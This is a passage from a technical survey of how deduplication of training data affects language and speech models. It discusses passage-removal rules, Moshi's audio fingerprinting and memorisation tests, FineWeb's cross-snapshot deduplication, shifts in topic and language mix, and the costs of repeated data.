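| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 33 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule mostly removes boilerplate. It should also catch many altered copies that a 50-token rule misses, because a changed word prevents a match only in its own sentence. If five random changes fall in a paragraph of five 20-token sentences, about a third of the sentences stay intact. The rule still misses a template with a different name in every sentence, because it replaces only numbers with a placeholder. Wang and colleagues did not measure memorisation. The rule keeps 11 copies of a short passage, so it is clearly not meant to prevent memorisation.

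They tested how removing repeated passages affects a model's ability. Document-level MinHash reduced FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion, and their passage rule reduced it to 905 billion. Using a suffix array instead of their rule left 937 billion, and keeping exactly one copy of every passage left 800 billion. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 295 billion tokens from each version. The average score on eight standard tests was 51.5 after MinHash alone, 52.1 with one copy of each passage, 52.8 with the suffix array and 52.9 with their rule. The gain from removing passages looks real, but their rule's 0.1-point lead over the suffix array could easily be chance, since each method has only one score. On web pages containing code, the rule removed 11% of the tokens and raised the average on five tests from 38.0 to 41.4, compared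 with no deduplication.

### What passage removal can damage

Penedo and colleagues had less success with FineWeb. After deduplicating within each snapshot, they tried three ways of removing repeated lines or groups of lines across all snapshots. The three methods deleted between 78% and 85% of the tokens, and every resulting model was worse than the one trained without this step. The snapshots still shared many whole pages, so the rules deleted far more than boilerplate. In the Tencent experiment, keeping one copy of each passage removed only 21%, because MinHash had already removed repeated pages across the corpus.

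Even lighter cuts remove text that somebody might want. *Dolma* (2024) reports that removing repeated paragraphs from the Dolma corpus cut 18.7% of paragraphs, including empty ones. Its example of a repeated paragraph is the byline under all articles by the same author, which is the credit that Lee and colleagues feared losing. The developers ran this step last because it can disrupt the content of a page. The *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024), on a family of Chinese language models, found that removing repeated paragraphs caught many repeated advertisements that a junk filter had missed, but could make pages less coherent. The pipeline in *UnifiedCrawl* (2024), for languages with little web text, removes copyright notices, headers and footers and then discards any document that has become very short, so it can lose whole pages that have little text of their own.

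Legal wording is especially likely to be deleted because it is long, fixed and very common. RefinedWeb's program deletes every copy of a repeated passage without keeping one. If a rule like that were applied separately to each of a corpus's 56 parts, a licence paragraph with 408 identical copies would have about 0.3 copies left on average, so in most cases it would disappear. The Tencent rule always keeps at least one copy, but a licence paragraph of more than 512 characters would normally stay on one page and be deleted from all the others it applies to. A byline of 60 characters is less likely to be deleted because it falls below the 100-character minimum, unless it stands next to a repeated footer.

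One Tencent result suggests that second copies, though they add clutter, may also help a model learn facts. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, the model trained on one copy of each passage scored 24.3, compared with 27.7 after MinHash alone and 28.1 with the rule that keeps more copies of short and rare repeats.

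## Repeated audio in the speech model Moshi

Radio stations and podcasts play the same adverts and jingles many times, so a corpus of recordings contains repeated passages just as a web corpus does. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that talks with people in real time, built by Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris. Kyutai trained one version on the raw audio and another without the segments that recurred most, then prompted each with the first three seconds of the most frequent segment. The version trained on the raw audio almost always completed the segment, while the other never did.

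### What a speech model can copy

Moshi works on sound directly, whereas most voice assistants convert speech into text, have a language model write an answer, and turn the answer back into speech. A separate program, Mimi, converts sound into tokens and back. For each 80-millisecond step of speech, Moshi predicts one text token and eight audio tokens, so 16 seconds takes 200 text tokens and 1,600 audio tokens. The text token and the first audio token of each step mostly determine what the model says, and the other seven mostly determine how it sounds.

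A speech model can copy a speaker's pitch and tone and the music in the background, as well as the words. Défossez and colleagues name the risks of reproducing copyrighted recordings and of generating speech in a person's voice without permission. The second risk hardly arises with text models, which can repeat the wording of an advert but not the voice of the actor who read it.

Moshi started as a text model with 7 billion parameters, which the team then trained on 7 million hours of audio, mostly English speech. They transcribed the audio with Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI.

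### How the program finds repeated segments

Two broadcasts of one advert rarely match byte for byte, because broadcasters compress sound and adjust its volume. Hashing the files would miss most copies. The Kyutai team used audio fingerprinting instead, which reduces a recording to a sparse pattern of its strongest sounds and searches for the same pattern elsewhere. Their version follows an algorithm that Avery Wang, a founder of the music-recognition service Shazam, published in 2003. It works in six steps:

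1. The program computes a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each range of pitches is at each moment. The grid has 64 bands between 200 and 3,000 hertz and 40 time steps per second.
2. It keeps only the points that are louder than average, form a peak within a short stretch of time, and lie in the strongest band at their moment.
3. For each point, it finds the nearest earlier and the nearest later point that lie about 4 to 20 time steps away. The three bands and the two time gaps together form a signature. About 67 million different signatures are possible (64³ × 16²).
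4. It looks up each recording's signatures in a table of all the others and checks the timing of the matches. If an advert starts at second 100 of one recording and second 700 of another, all the true matches are 600 seconds apart, while chance matches scatter.
5. It extracts the segments that match often enough, typically ten times or more, and merges their signatures into one set.
6. During training, it compares each piece of audio with this set and skips the piece if the match exceeds a threshold.

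This procedure finds copies of the same recording, so if two actors read the same script, their peaks fall in different places and the program finds no match. The program would probably also miss a copy played faster or at a higher pitch, because the copy's bands or gaps would change. It has an option to let each gap differ by one time step, but this takes more computation, and the team switched it off for deduplication.

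Most deduplication methods for text leave one copy in the corpus. Step 6 skips every copy, including the first, so the model trains on a frequent segment only if the program misses a copy. Segments with fewer than about ten matches stay in the corpus with all their copies.

### The test on the most frequent segment

For the test, the researchers used a 16-second segment, the most frequent one that was long enough and easy to recognise from both its sound and its transcript. They do not report how many copies of it there were or how many hours of audio the filter removed.

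Défossez and colleagues generated 100,000 pieces of audio in each setting and counted how many reproduced the segment. At first they searched the output by both sound and transcript, but searching by transcript found more of the copies. They then checked the candidates by hand and discarded any that were not exact. In some settings the model started without a prompt, and in others it continued the segment's first three seconds. They also varied the temperature, which at 0 makes the model always choose the most likely token. The table gives their results for the model before it was trained for conversation.

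| Training audio | Prompt | Temperature | Share that reproduced the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | 0 | 0.00% |
| Raw | None | 0.6 | 0.13% |
| Raw | None | 0.8 | 0.19% |
| Raw | None | 1.0 | 0.16% |
| Raw | First 3 seconds | 0 | 100.00% |
| Raw | First 3 seconds | 0.8 | 98.40% |
| Without frequent segments | None | 0 and 0.8 | 0.00% |
| Without frequent segments | First 3 seconds | 0 and 0.8 | 0.00% |

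The rows at temperature 0 are less informative than the others because always taking the most likely token gives the same output every time, so each figure describes one piece of audio rather than 100,000. The rows at 0.6 and above come from random sampling. A rate of 0.19% means that 190 of 100,000 outputs copied the same 16-second segment, from a model trained on 7 million hours of audio. The three-second prompt raised the rate about 500-fold.

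With zero copies in 100,000 attempts, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.003%. At temperature 0.8, without a prompt, the filter therefore reduced copying of this segment at least 60-fold. The prompted result is stronger still, and it differs from the C4 retest, where deduplication did not help with the most frequent passages when the model continued them from their beginning. This is probably because the audio filter removes all the copies it finds instead of leaving one, and because recompressing a recording leaves most of its peaks in place, so altered copies still match, whereas altered text templates often go undetected.

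The main weakness is that the researchers tested only one segment, and it was the one most likely to give a good result. The matching program selected it as the most frequent, the team preferred a segment that was easy to detect, and the same program then removed it from the training data. The test shows that a model does not reproduce a segment that the filter catches. It does not estimate how many repeated segments the filter misses, or how often the model reproduces segments with five or nine copies, which the filter does not remove. A stronger test would sample segments at many copy counts, as Carlini and colleagues did for text.

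### Fine-tuning for conversation

After this first stage, the team trained the model to converse, using simulated two-speaker audio, 2,000 hours of recorded phone calls, and more than 20,000 hours of synthetic dialogue in which Moshi always speaks in the same actor's voice. The fine-tuned model did not reproduce the segment in 1,000 generations, even when the team had left the frequent segments in the training data.

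The unprompted result is weak evidence. At the earlier rate of 0.19%, one would expect about two copies in 1,000 generations, with a 15% chance of seeing none even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. With the three-second prompt, the earlier model would have produced about 984 copies, so zero copies is a real change. Part of that change may come from the voice. If the fine-tuned model reproduced the words in its own voice, the check by hand might have rejected the output as inexact. The paper does not say how the team would have counted such a case.

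Défossez and colleagues warn that the fine-tuning may not be enough by itself to prevent copying, because someone could override it. Kyutai has released the model, so anyone can train it further. Removing the segments before training is safer, since further training on other data cannot bring back a recording that the model never trained on.

### Copying in the sound generator TANGO

An earlier study, *Generation or Replication* (Bralios, Wichern and colleagues, 2023), looked for copying in TANGO, a diffusion model that generates sound effects and short scenes rather than conversation. TANGO turns a written description into a ten-second clip. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a spectrogram of the described sound remains. Its training set, AudioCaps, has about 45,000 captioned clips.

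The researchers also trained TANGO on 1,000 and 5,000 of these clips, for 62,200 steps each, the maximum for the full model. A clip in the smallest set therefore came up about 45 times as often as a clip in the full set. The researchers gave each model the captions from its own training data and searched for generated clips that nearly matched a training clip.

With 1,000 training clips, over 90% of the output was almost identical to training audio. With 5,000, the researchers inspected the 178 likeliest matches by each of two similarity measures and confirmed 57 copies, about 1% of the output. Only two of the 57 appeared in both sets of matches, which suggests that both measures missed many others. With the full training set, the researchers confirmed roughly 5 to 10 copies per 10,000 generated clips. The trend is still clear and matches the results for text, where models also copy more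 when they train on the same item more often.

Bralios and colleagues also confirmed 88 clusters of duplicates in AudioCaps, containing 257 clips in total. Some of these clips came from different YouTube videos with the same opening sound. The researchers found no generated clip that reproduced any of them. This is weak evidence about the effects of deduplication, because the clusters had only about three clips each and the researchers did not train a model without the duplicates. Their program had proposed 276 clusters, and they rejected more than two thirds after checking by hand, which shows how unreliable automatic matching can be.

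### Removal counts in two audio pipelines

Two data sets from 2026 show how much audio current deduplication methods remove. The amounts differ greatly because the methods define duplicates differently.

| Data set | What counts as a duplicate | Clips removed | Share of starting clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Audio-XL | Identical sound data | 151.1 million | 10.3% |
| LAION-Audio-XL | Matching fingerprints | 1.2 million | 0.1% |
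| LAION-Audio-XL | Embedding similarity above 0.995 | 18.2 million | 1.2% |
| AudioDER | Embedding similarity of at least 0.93 to 0.96 | 289,616 | 48.9% |

In *LAION-Audio-XL*, Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues (2026) collected 1.48 billion clips, mostly from YouTube, to train models that match recordings with written descriptions. To find exact duplicates, they converted every clip to a common format and hashed it. Copies of ten files accounted for 73.6 million of the 151.1 million removals. Among the sources with reported counts, Common Crawl was by far the most repetitive. Exact matching and fingerprinting together cut its audio from 141.5 million clips to 51.5 million.

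The fingerprint step removed so little partly because exact matching had already run, and partly because it compares whole clips. It scores a pair by dividing the number of shared fingerprints by the square root of the product of the two clips' totals, and links pairs that score at least 0.5. Suppose two 120-second clips both contain the same 16-second advert and their fingerprints are spread evenly over time. The pair scores 16/120, or 0.13, and both clips stay. Even a clip of the advert alone scores only 0.37 against a 120-second clip that contains all of it. Wijngaard and colleagues set the rule this way to avoid matches on short shared fragments. It misses a repeated advert for the same reason that MinHash misses a quoted paragraph. The Moshi program instead looks for segments inside recordings.

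The third step follows SemDeDup, with embeddings computed from the sound. The researchers listened to sample pairs and found that repeated recordings were mostly limited to pairs with a similarity of 0.995 or more. Because their models cannot generate sound, the models cannot be tested for copying as Moshi was. The researchers also trained no model on the data before deduplication. They therefore report removal counts but have no evidence of how the removal affected a model.

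Hui, Su and colleagues (2026) did compare models in *AudioDER*. To fine-tune a model that answers questions about audio, they combined eight public data sets of sound effects, music and speech, with 592,810 examples in total. They computed embeddings with CLAP, a model that places recordings and descriptions in a shared space. They went through the clips in order and kept a clip only if its similarity to every clip already kept was below 0.93 for sound effects, 0.95 for music or 0.96 for speech. They chose these thresholds with a formula that weighs how well the kept clips represent the rest against how close the kept clips are to one another.

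A filter this loose probably removes many clips that are not copies. Bralios and colleagues found that CLAP embeddings mostly pick out clips with similar content, such as two different recordings of snoring. Acoustic redundancy, as Hui and colleagues use the term, is therefore closer to many clips of the same kind of sound than to several copies of one recording.

After a quality check, 286,300 examples remained. Hui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on three versions of the data and reported its accuracy on three question-answering tests.

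| Fine-tuning data | Examples | MMAU | MMSU | MMAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 592,810 | 69.40% | 59.33% | 50.10% |
| Random subset | 286,300 | 70.00% | 58.43% | 50.40% |
| Filtered by similarity | 286,300 | 71.50% | 61.35% | 51.20% |

The filtered set did best on all three tests, but the margins are small. On the 1,000 questions the researchers used from MMAU, its lead over the random subset is 15. They report one score per data set and chose the best checkpoint from each run, which adds to the uncertainty.

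The filter also changed the mix of data sources. It processed data sets with human annotations first, so these lost fewer clips, and their share of the examples rose from 23% to 39%. Better annotations could explain some or all of the gain. A fairer control would be a random subset with the same share of examples from each source as the filtered set.

### Voices, accents and types of recording

None of these four papers measures the share of voices or accents before and after deduplication. Défossez and colleagues instead tested whether Moshi starts speaking in the voice of the person it is talking to. In 100 hours of generated conversation, a speaker-recognition model judged 98.7% of Moshi's segments closer to Moshi's own first segment than to the other speaker's. The researchers attribute this to fine-tuning with a single actor's voice. This fine-tuning determines the finished model's voice,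 whatever the balance of the corpus. The balance could still affect how well the model understands people with different accents, but the team did not test that.

An invented example shows how much removing repeated audio could affect balance. Suppose a 16-second advert occurs 5,000 times in a corpus of 10,000 hours. The copies fill 22 hours, or 0.22% of the corpus, with one voice. If the corpus has 300 hours of speech in the actor's accent, removing the copies lowers that accent's share only from 3.0% to 2.8%. If it has 30 hours, the share falls from 0.30% to 0.08%. The corpus loses almost no distinct speech in either case, but the rarer accent loses nearly three quarters of its hours. A filter like Moshi's, which keeps no copy, would also remove all speech by an actor who appears only in that advert.

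For broad types of recording, the counts in *AudioDER* do allow a comparison. Each clip counts under the type of its source data set, so some clips counted as sound effects also contain speech. The similarity filter removed 48% of the sound effects, 37% of the music and 52% of the speech. Because these rates are fairly close, the mix changed little:

| Type | Share before filtering | Share after filtering |
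|---|---|---|
| Sound effects | 55.8% | 56.7% |
| Music | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Speech | 38.2% | 35.8% |

The mix of sources changed much more. CompA-R, a set of automatically generated questions about YouTube clips, lost 72% of its examples and fell from 33% of the data to 18%. AudioCaps, which has human-written captions, lost 13% and rose from 15% to 26%. The shares of broad categories can therefore stay almost constant while the shares of the sources within them change.

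In LAION-Audio-XL, deduplication lowered the share of clips from Common Crawl from about 10% to 4%. The researchers labelled type of sound, language, and speakers' age and gender only after deduplicating, so they have no earlier figures to compare. Speech fell from 75.3% of the deduplicated clips to 44.8% of the final training set because a later selection step favoured rarer sounds and the researchers excluded clips longer than 30 seconds.

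Training with equal amounts of speech, music and other sounds lowered the average score on 30 tasks from 43.0% to 41.7%. A drop would be expected, since 18 of the tasks involve speech and the model trained on less of it.

Filters that use embeddings could affect voices more directly than those that use fingerprints. In a sample of 735,000 clips, Wijngaard and colleagues' embeddings flagged pairs that the earlier steps had missed. Most of these were very short, such as single utterances and wake words, the phrases that activate a voice assistant. Such a filter might flag recordings of different people saying the same phrase as duplicates and remove some of those voices from the data. The researchers left clips shorter than two seconds out of the final comparison, which lowers this risk.

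The speech in AudioDER raises the same concern on a larger scale. The examples counted as speech all came from LibriTTS-R, a collection of audiobook readings, and the filter removed 117,626 of its 226,183 segments. These are mostly different sentences, so few of them can be copies in the usual sense. Segments by the same reader, recorded with the same microphone, probably have similar embeddings. If so, the filter would have removed a larger share from the readers with the most segments, making the balance of voices more even. Hui and colleagues did not count readers, but LibriTTS-R records who read each segment, so anyone with the list of kept segments could do so.

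## FineWeb: how deduplicating across crawls changed what was kept

Deduplication also changed the mix of text in FineWeb, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data sets, released in 2024. Penedo and colleagues compared two ways of deduplicating it. Removing near-duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots left 4 trillion tokens, while removing them only within each snapshot left 20 trillion. Models trained on the larger, more repetitive version scored better on standard tests, probably because deduplicating across snapshots reduced the share of pages that stay online for years, which were better than average.

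### Two ways to deduplicate 36 trillion tokens

The team first removed pages from adult sites, pages not in English, and pages that failed simple checks for quality and repetition, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Both designs then used the MinHash settings described earlier and differed only in how widely they searched for copies.

To compare the versions, Penedo and colleagues trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters on each, using different random seeds and different random samples of 350 billion tokens. They averaged the models' scores on tests of common sense, school science and general knowledge, and used models trained on RefinedWeb as a baseline.

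To deduplicate across snapshots, the program started with the newest one, 2023-50 (the year and week of the crawl), and worked back in time, comparing each older snapshot with all the newer ones. The oldest snapshots therefore lost the most text, up to 90%. A model trained on the result scored only slightly better than one trained on data without any deduplication, and far below the RefinedWeb model. A model trained on data deduplicated only within each snapshot matched the RefinedWeb model.

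### The leftovers of an old snapshot

Penedo and colleagues expected the stricter method to give better scores. To find out why it did not, they looked at one early snapshot, 2013-48, from which it had kept about 31 billion tokens and removed about 460 billion. By these figures it kept 6% of the snapshot, though the paper says 10%.

The FineWeb researchers deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens. They trained one model on this text and another on the 31 billion tokens that the program had kept. The model trained on the removed text scored higher. In the samples the researchers read, the kept text had more adverts, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

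The following steps would produce this result:

1. A useful page, such as a manual or a reference article, often stays online for years, so the crawler collects it again and again. Many spam pages disappear or change between visits.
2. The program starts with the newest snapshot, so it keeps the latest copy of a lasting page and deletes the copies in all older snapshots.
3. An old snapshot is left with pages that have no close match in any later one.
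4. Adverts and keyword lists make up a large part of these leftovers.
5. In the corpus as a whole, a page that the crawler found 50 times now counts as much as an advert that it found once.

Deduplicating across snapshots can change the balance of a corpus even when the distinct pages stay the same. In an invented example, a million lasting pages appear in 20 snapshots each, and ten million short-lived pages appear in one each. If duplicates are removed only within snapshots, the lasting pages make up 20 million of 30 million documents, or 67%, whereas removing them across snapshots reduces that to one million of 11 million, or 9%.

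Penedo and colleagues measured the token counts and test scores, but partly inferred the explanation for them. They did not measure how long pages stayed online, and they judged the adverts by eye without counting them. They also tested only one snapshot, whose 31 billion tokens are less than 1% of the corpus's 4 trillion. That is too few to explain the whole corpus's poor score unless many other snapshots were left with similar text.

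A later corpus, CuraWeb, gives some evidence, of a more direct kind, that copied pages are slightly better. Li and colleagues scored documents for knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning, using a small model trained on GPT-4o's ratings. Removing near-duplicates lowered the average combined score from 0.313 to 0.300. Given the document counts, the removed documents must have averaged about 0.32. The difference is small, and it covers only near-duplicates in text already filtered for quality, because the developers had removed exact copies earlier.

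The order of filtering and deduplication may also matter. The pages left from the 2013-48 snapshot had passed only the basic filters, and the FineWeb team added stricter ones after it had settled on deduplication within snapshots. The experiment therefore does not show whether better filters would have removed the leftover adverts and made deduplication across snapshots competitive. Several later pipelines, including those in *Olmo 3*, *K2-V2* and the *Beam Model Technical Report*, deduplicate across snapshots and then use quality to choose which pages to keep or repeat.

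### Large clusters, small clusters and failed alternatives

Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents that appear in every crawl. They think that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 documents can do harm. There were roughly 100 crawls, so a cluster of this size may be a single page collected once per crawl.

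Deduplicating within each snapshot leaves at most one document per cluster in that snapshot. This cuts a cluster of 300,000 template pages to 96 documents or fewer, but keeps all 40 copies of a page that appears once in each of 40 snapshots. The results fit the hypothesis, but the team did not test it directly, for example by training models on data with only clusters of a certain size removed.

They did try four lighter ways of removing repetition across snapshots, including the three line-based rules described earlier. They applied each to the 20 trillion tokens left by the within-snapshot method:

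| Rule applied across all snapshots | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| No further removal | 20 trillion |
| Keep one document per web address | 5.6 trillion |
| Keep one copy of each line | 4.4 trillion |
| Keep one copy of each three-line span, ignoring differences in digits | 3.7 trillion |
| Keep one copy of each line of ten or more words, then drop documents with fewer than three sentences | 2.9 trillion |

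Like the line-based rules, the rule for web addresses produced a worse model than no further removal. It leaves every remaining page whole, so the worse result cannot be due to gaps in the text. This fits the idea that pages that stay online for a long time should get extra weight. But the same address can hold different text over time, as with a newspaper's front page, so the rule also deletes some text that is not a copy.

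### What the test scores can miss

A sample of a corpus contains fewer copies of each document than the whole corpus, so a model trained on the sample is exposed to less duplication. Penedo and colleagues simulated an extreme case of 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each. In a sample of a billion tokens, almost every document appears only once. In a sample of 350 billion tokens, the size they used for their tests, each document would appear 1.75 times on average, and in a trillion tokens five times.

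The FineWeb models therefore trained on the better mix of pages, with few pages repeated more than a handful of times. In training on all 20 trillion tokens, a page that stayed online across the crawls could appear up to 96 times. Test scores from models trained on a small sample do not show whether so many repeats would waste training or increase copying. The increase in copying may be modest, because Wei and colleagues found in the Hubble experiments that the same number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus.

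Tests on a second corpus, RedPajama-V2, give mixed support. The corpus has 113 billion documents in five languages from 84 snapshots. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024, *RedPajama*) trained models with 468 million parameters on 100 billion tokens from different versions of it. On the newest snapshot alone, removing exact copies hardly changed average test accuracy, which was 36.4% without deduplication and 36.2% with it.

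A model trained on that one snapshot, after near-duplicate removal and C4's filters, scored 36.8%. A model trained on nine snapshots that the team had deduplicated together and filtered the same way scored 35.3%. The lower score is consistent with the FineWeb result, but the nine snapshots also contain different pages, and a gap of 1.5 points between such small models could have other causes.

### Which copy survives

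The rule for choosing which copy of a document to keep can change the sources and dates in a corpus, even when the number of documents removed stays the same. Suppose 99 aggregator sites copy a news agency's report without changing the text. FineWeb chooses a copy at random, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of keeping the agency's page. A rule that prefers the agency as a source would always keep its page, and a rule that prefers the newest copy would keep whichever page was crawled last.

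Keeping a random copy of each duplicate within a snapshot has almost no effect on crawl dates, since all the copies come from the same crawl, but keeping the newest copy across snapshots has a large effect. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) compared pages by MinHash and kept the most recently crawled page in each matching pair. Fewer than 40% of the pages collected before February 2023 remained, and fewer than 20% of those collected around 2020.

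RedPajama-V2 also processes crawls from newest to oldest, but identifies only exact copies. Weber and colleagues keep every document in the published data and supply a list of duplicates, so that users can decide whether to delete them. They expected fewer unique documents in older crawls because the program compares these with more of the others. The number of unique documents also dropped suddenly for the crawls from 2014 to 2017, which they attribute to a different list of starting addresses for the crawler.

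Even before deduplication, the snapshots from 2014 to 2016 had far fewer documents than later ones, up to ten times fewer for German. The low counts in RedPajama-V2 therefore reflect both a smaller crawl and the survivor rule, and the published counts do not show how much each contributed.

A crawl date is also a poor guide to the age of a text. Under a newest-first rule, an essay that went online in 2012 and was still there in 2023 would stay in the corpus with a 2023 date. If the page has changed slightly, near-duplicate removal keeps only the latest version, which gives the model newer facts but deletes the earlier versions.

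In practice many old versions remain. *Dated Data* (2024) examined why language models' knowledge is often older than their stated training-data cutoff implies. One cause was that deduplication had missed many near-identical versions of the same Wikipedia article, and another was that new Common Crawl snapshots contain a lot of old text. A newest-first rule can update a model's knowledge of a page only when the deduplication program recognises the old and new versions as copies.

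Other pipelines, such as those for Beam and K2-V2 described earlier, rank documents by source and quality. Favouring trusted sources probably improves the average page, but it attributes to them text that many sites share. Removing exact copies across all crawls cut *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic web pages, from 786 million documents to 111 million. The corpus also records how often and when the crawler found each text, and at which addresses, so users can still see dates that would be lost if only one copy's details were kept.

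### Topic shares before and after deduplication

Penedo and colleagues compared the topics in FineWeb with those in FineWeb-Edu, its selection of educational pages, but this comparison shows the effect of a quality filter. The counts for Beam and CuraWeb show the effect of deduplication more directly. The table gives each topic's share of the corpus at successive stages, measured in tokens for Beam (excluding other languages) and in documents for CuraWeb.

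| Corpus and topic | Before near-duplicate removal | After near-duplicate removal | After semantic deduplication | After quality filtering or sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, science and technology | 6.2% | 7.6% | – | 23.5% |
| Beam, mathematics | 0.8% | 1.0% | – | 3.1% |
| Beam, code | 2.2% | 2.2% | – | 4.7% |
| Beam, other English | 90.8% | 89.2% | – | 68.7% |
| CuraWeb, science and technology | 20.4% | 25.1% | 19.5% | 33.6% |
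| CuraWeb, mathematics | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| CuraWeb, code | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

In both corpora, near-duplicate removal raised the share of science and technology text by a little over a fifth. The two teams used different definitions of the topic and different filters, so the close agreement may be luck, but the increase itself is probably real. Shopping pages, listings and other general web text have more templates and mirrors than technical writing, so deduplication removes a larger share of them.

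Later steps changed the mix much more than deduplication did. In Beam, near-duplicate removal cut the share of other English text by less than two percentage points, and quality filters then cut it by another 20. In CuraWeb, the entropy of the topic mix barely changed during deduplication, even though the share of science and technology rose by nearly five points and then fell by more than five. Later selection by quality and diversity reduced the entropy by 0.122 bits.

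### Languages and state media

Removing exact copies reduced the share of English in RedPajama-V2. Among the 32.8 billion documents that most resembled Wikipedia in style, it cut English by 45%, from 37.0 to 20.5 trillion tokens. German, French, Spanish and Italian each lost between 21% and 28%. English therefore fell from 73% to 67% of the tokens, while German rose from 8.1% to 9.9% and Italian from 3.7% to 4.9%. This may be because the crawler returns to English sites more often, but the counts are not enough to confirm it. They also understate the total repetition, because exact matching misses near-duplicates.

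A change in the language mix is a poor predictor of how well a model performs in each language. *FineWeb2* (2025), the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb, reports that deduplication improved test scores much more in some languages than in others, and that the size of the improvement had no clear link to how much text a language has.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of copies across snapshots for one type of source, state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or strongly influences. It found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and FineWeb2, but only 58 million after removing copies across the whole collection. Almost all of the difference came from English, which fell from 79 million articles to 21 million. The other languages fell only from 39 million to 37 million, probably because FineWeb2 had already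 removed most copies across snapshots.

On average, FineWeb contains each English state media article nearly four times. An outlet that keeps its archive online gets more weight than one that deletes old articles, regardless of what it publishes. American outlets have 15.7 million English pages in this data and Russian ones 8.3 million, but these totals include repeated articles, so they do not show which countries' outlets deduplication across snapshots would affect most.

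Deduplicating across crawls would not necessarily reduce state media's overall share. In this count 27% of the English articles remained, while 20% of FineWeb's tokens remained in the earlier comparison of the two designs. These figures are not directly comparable, because one is a share of articles and the other a share of tokens, and the sets of snapshots and the filters differ. If they were comparable, state media's share would rise by about a third.

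The mix of state media also changed for a reason unrelated to deduplication. Among English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in the 2013 crawls to 93% in the 2025 crawls. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the sharp rise since 2024 to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. A newest-first rule keeps the last available copy, so it would preserve older articles from these publishers, but no deduplication rule can recover articles that the crawler never collected.

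### Technical documents and semantic deduplication

In CuraWeb, semantic deduplication reversed the gain that science and technology had made during near-duplicate removal. Near-duplicate removal left 7.97 billion documents, about 2.0 billion of them on science and technology. Semantic deduplication left 6.42 billion, about 1.25 billion of them on science and technology, so it removed about 37% of the documents on science and technology but only about 13% of the others.

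This happened even though Li and colleagues designed their points system to protect technical writing. The system lowered the rate of false matches in every similarity band, for example to 29.7% between 0.95 and 0.96 and to 44.4% between 0.90 and 0.92, but more than a fifth of matches in each band were still false. The rates also depend on the embedding model. Jina-v3, which the team rejected, gave high similarity scores to documents that only began alike, and more than 40% of its matches in the high bands were false.

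The false positive rates are not broken down by topic, so they cannot show how many of the 750 million removed science and technology documents were distinct. Some were probably real duplicates, such as the calculator pages described earlier, which a classifier might well label as technical. To check this directly, people or a stronger model could compare a sample of the removed technical documents with the ones the program kept.

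The later sampling step raised the share of science and technology to 33.6% by favouring such documents among those that had survived, but it could not bring back deleted ones. In discussing the technical share, Li and colleagues cite its rise from 19.7% to 33.6% over the whole pipeline and do not mention the drop at the semantic stage.

However, when Li and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models with and without semantic deduplication, the models trained with it scored higher on average. Template pages therefore seem to have done more harm than the false deletions, at least on the ten standard tests the team used. Losing documents on a narrow specialism, where the similarity scores are least reliable, would barely change an average over such tests.

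## Keeping or restoring copies of useful documents

FineWeb's snapshot test suggested that pages with many copies are often better than average. A pipeline that keeps only one copy of each page therefore also discards a sign of quality. Leaving the copies in wastes some of a model's capacity and leads it to memorise text, so several developers now remove all duplicates first and then repeat selected documents a few times. Test scores moderately support a small number of repeats, but few studies have checked how the repeats affect memorisation.

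### What repetition costs

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, measured how much repeated data harms language models. They trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main series, each model saw 90% of its tokens once, and the other 10% came from a small sample that it saw many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times takes up the same 10% of training as repeating 0.01% of it 1,000 times, so the researchers could vary the number of repeats while keeping that share fixed. They measured each model's prediction error on text outside the training data.

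A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data was repeated about 100 times, so that repeated text made up a tenth of the training tokens. Its error rose nearly to that of a 340-million-parameter model trained on unique text, so the repetition roughly halved its effective size. Repeating a larger sample fewer times or a smaller sample more times did much less harm.

The researchers explain this with a rough calculation. An 800-million-parameter model has an average error of about 2.0 per token on the usual logarithmic scale, and a 400-million one about 2.2. A fully memorised passage has an error of zero. If memorising the repeated tenth of the training data made the larger model as poor as the smaller one on everything else, its average training error would be 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. Memorising would therefore slightly lower the training error, even though the model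 would get worse at new text. The damage is greatest for repeated samples of intermediate size, because a model cannot memorise a large sample from a few repeats, and memorising a tiny one takes up little capacity.

Repeated training data did the most harm to a model's ability to reuse text from its own prompt, which was tested with the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel repeated 11 times in a row. When only 3% of training tokens were repeated, at the worst number of repeats, effective model size fell by two-thirds on this test and by at most 15% on ordinary text. Repeated data also weakened induction heads, the parts of a model that look up an earlier occurrence of the current words and predict that the same text will follow.

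The harmful range moves towards fewer repeats as models grow. Text repeated 1,220 times did the most damage to models with between 10 and 100 million parameters, while text repeated 122 times did the most damage at around a billion. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated that text repeated twice would significantly damage models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They assumed training on only 100 billion tokens, and expected less damage in practice because large models train on far more. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds a similar pattern when a model trains on a whole data set for several epochs. The model still learns from repeated tokens, but the penalty grows faster than the number of repeats, and is higher for larger models and smaller sets of unique text.

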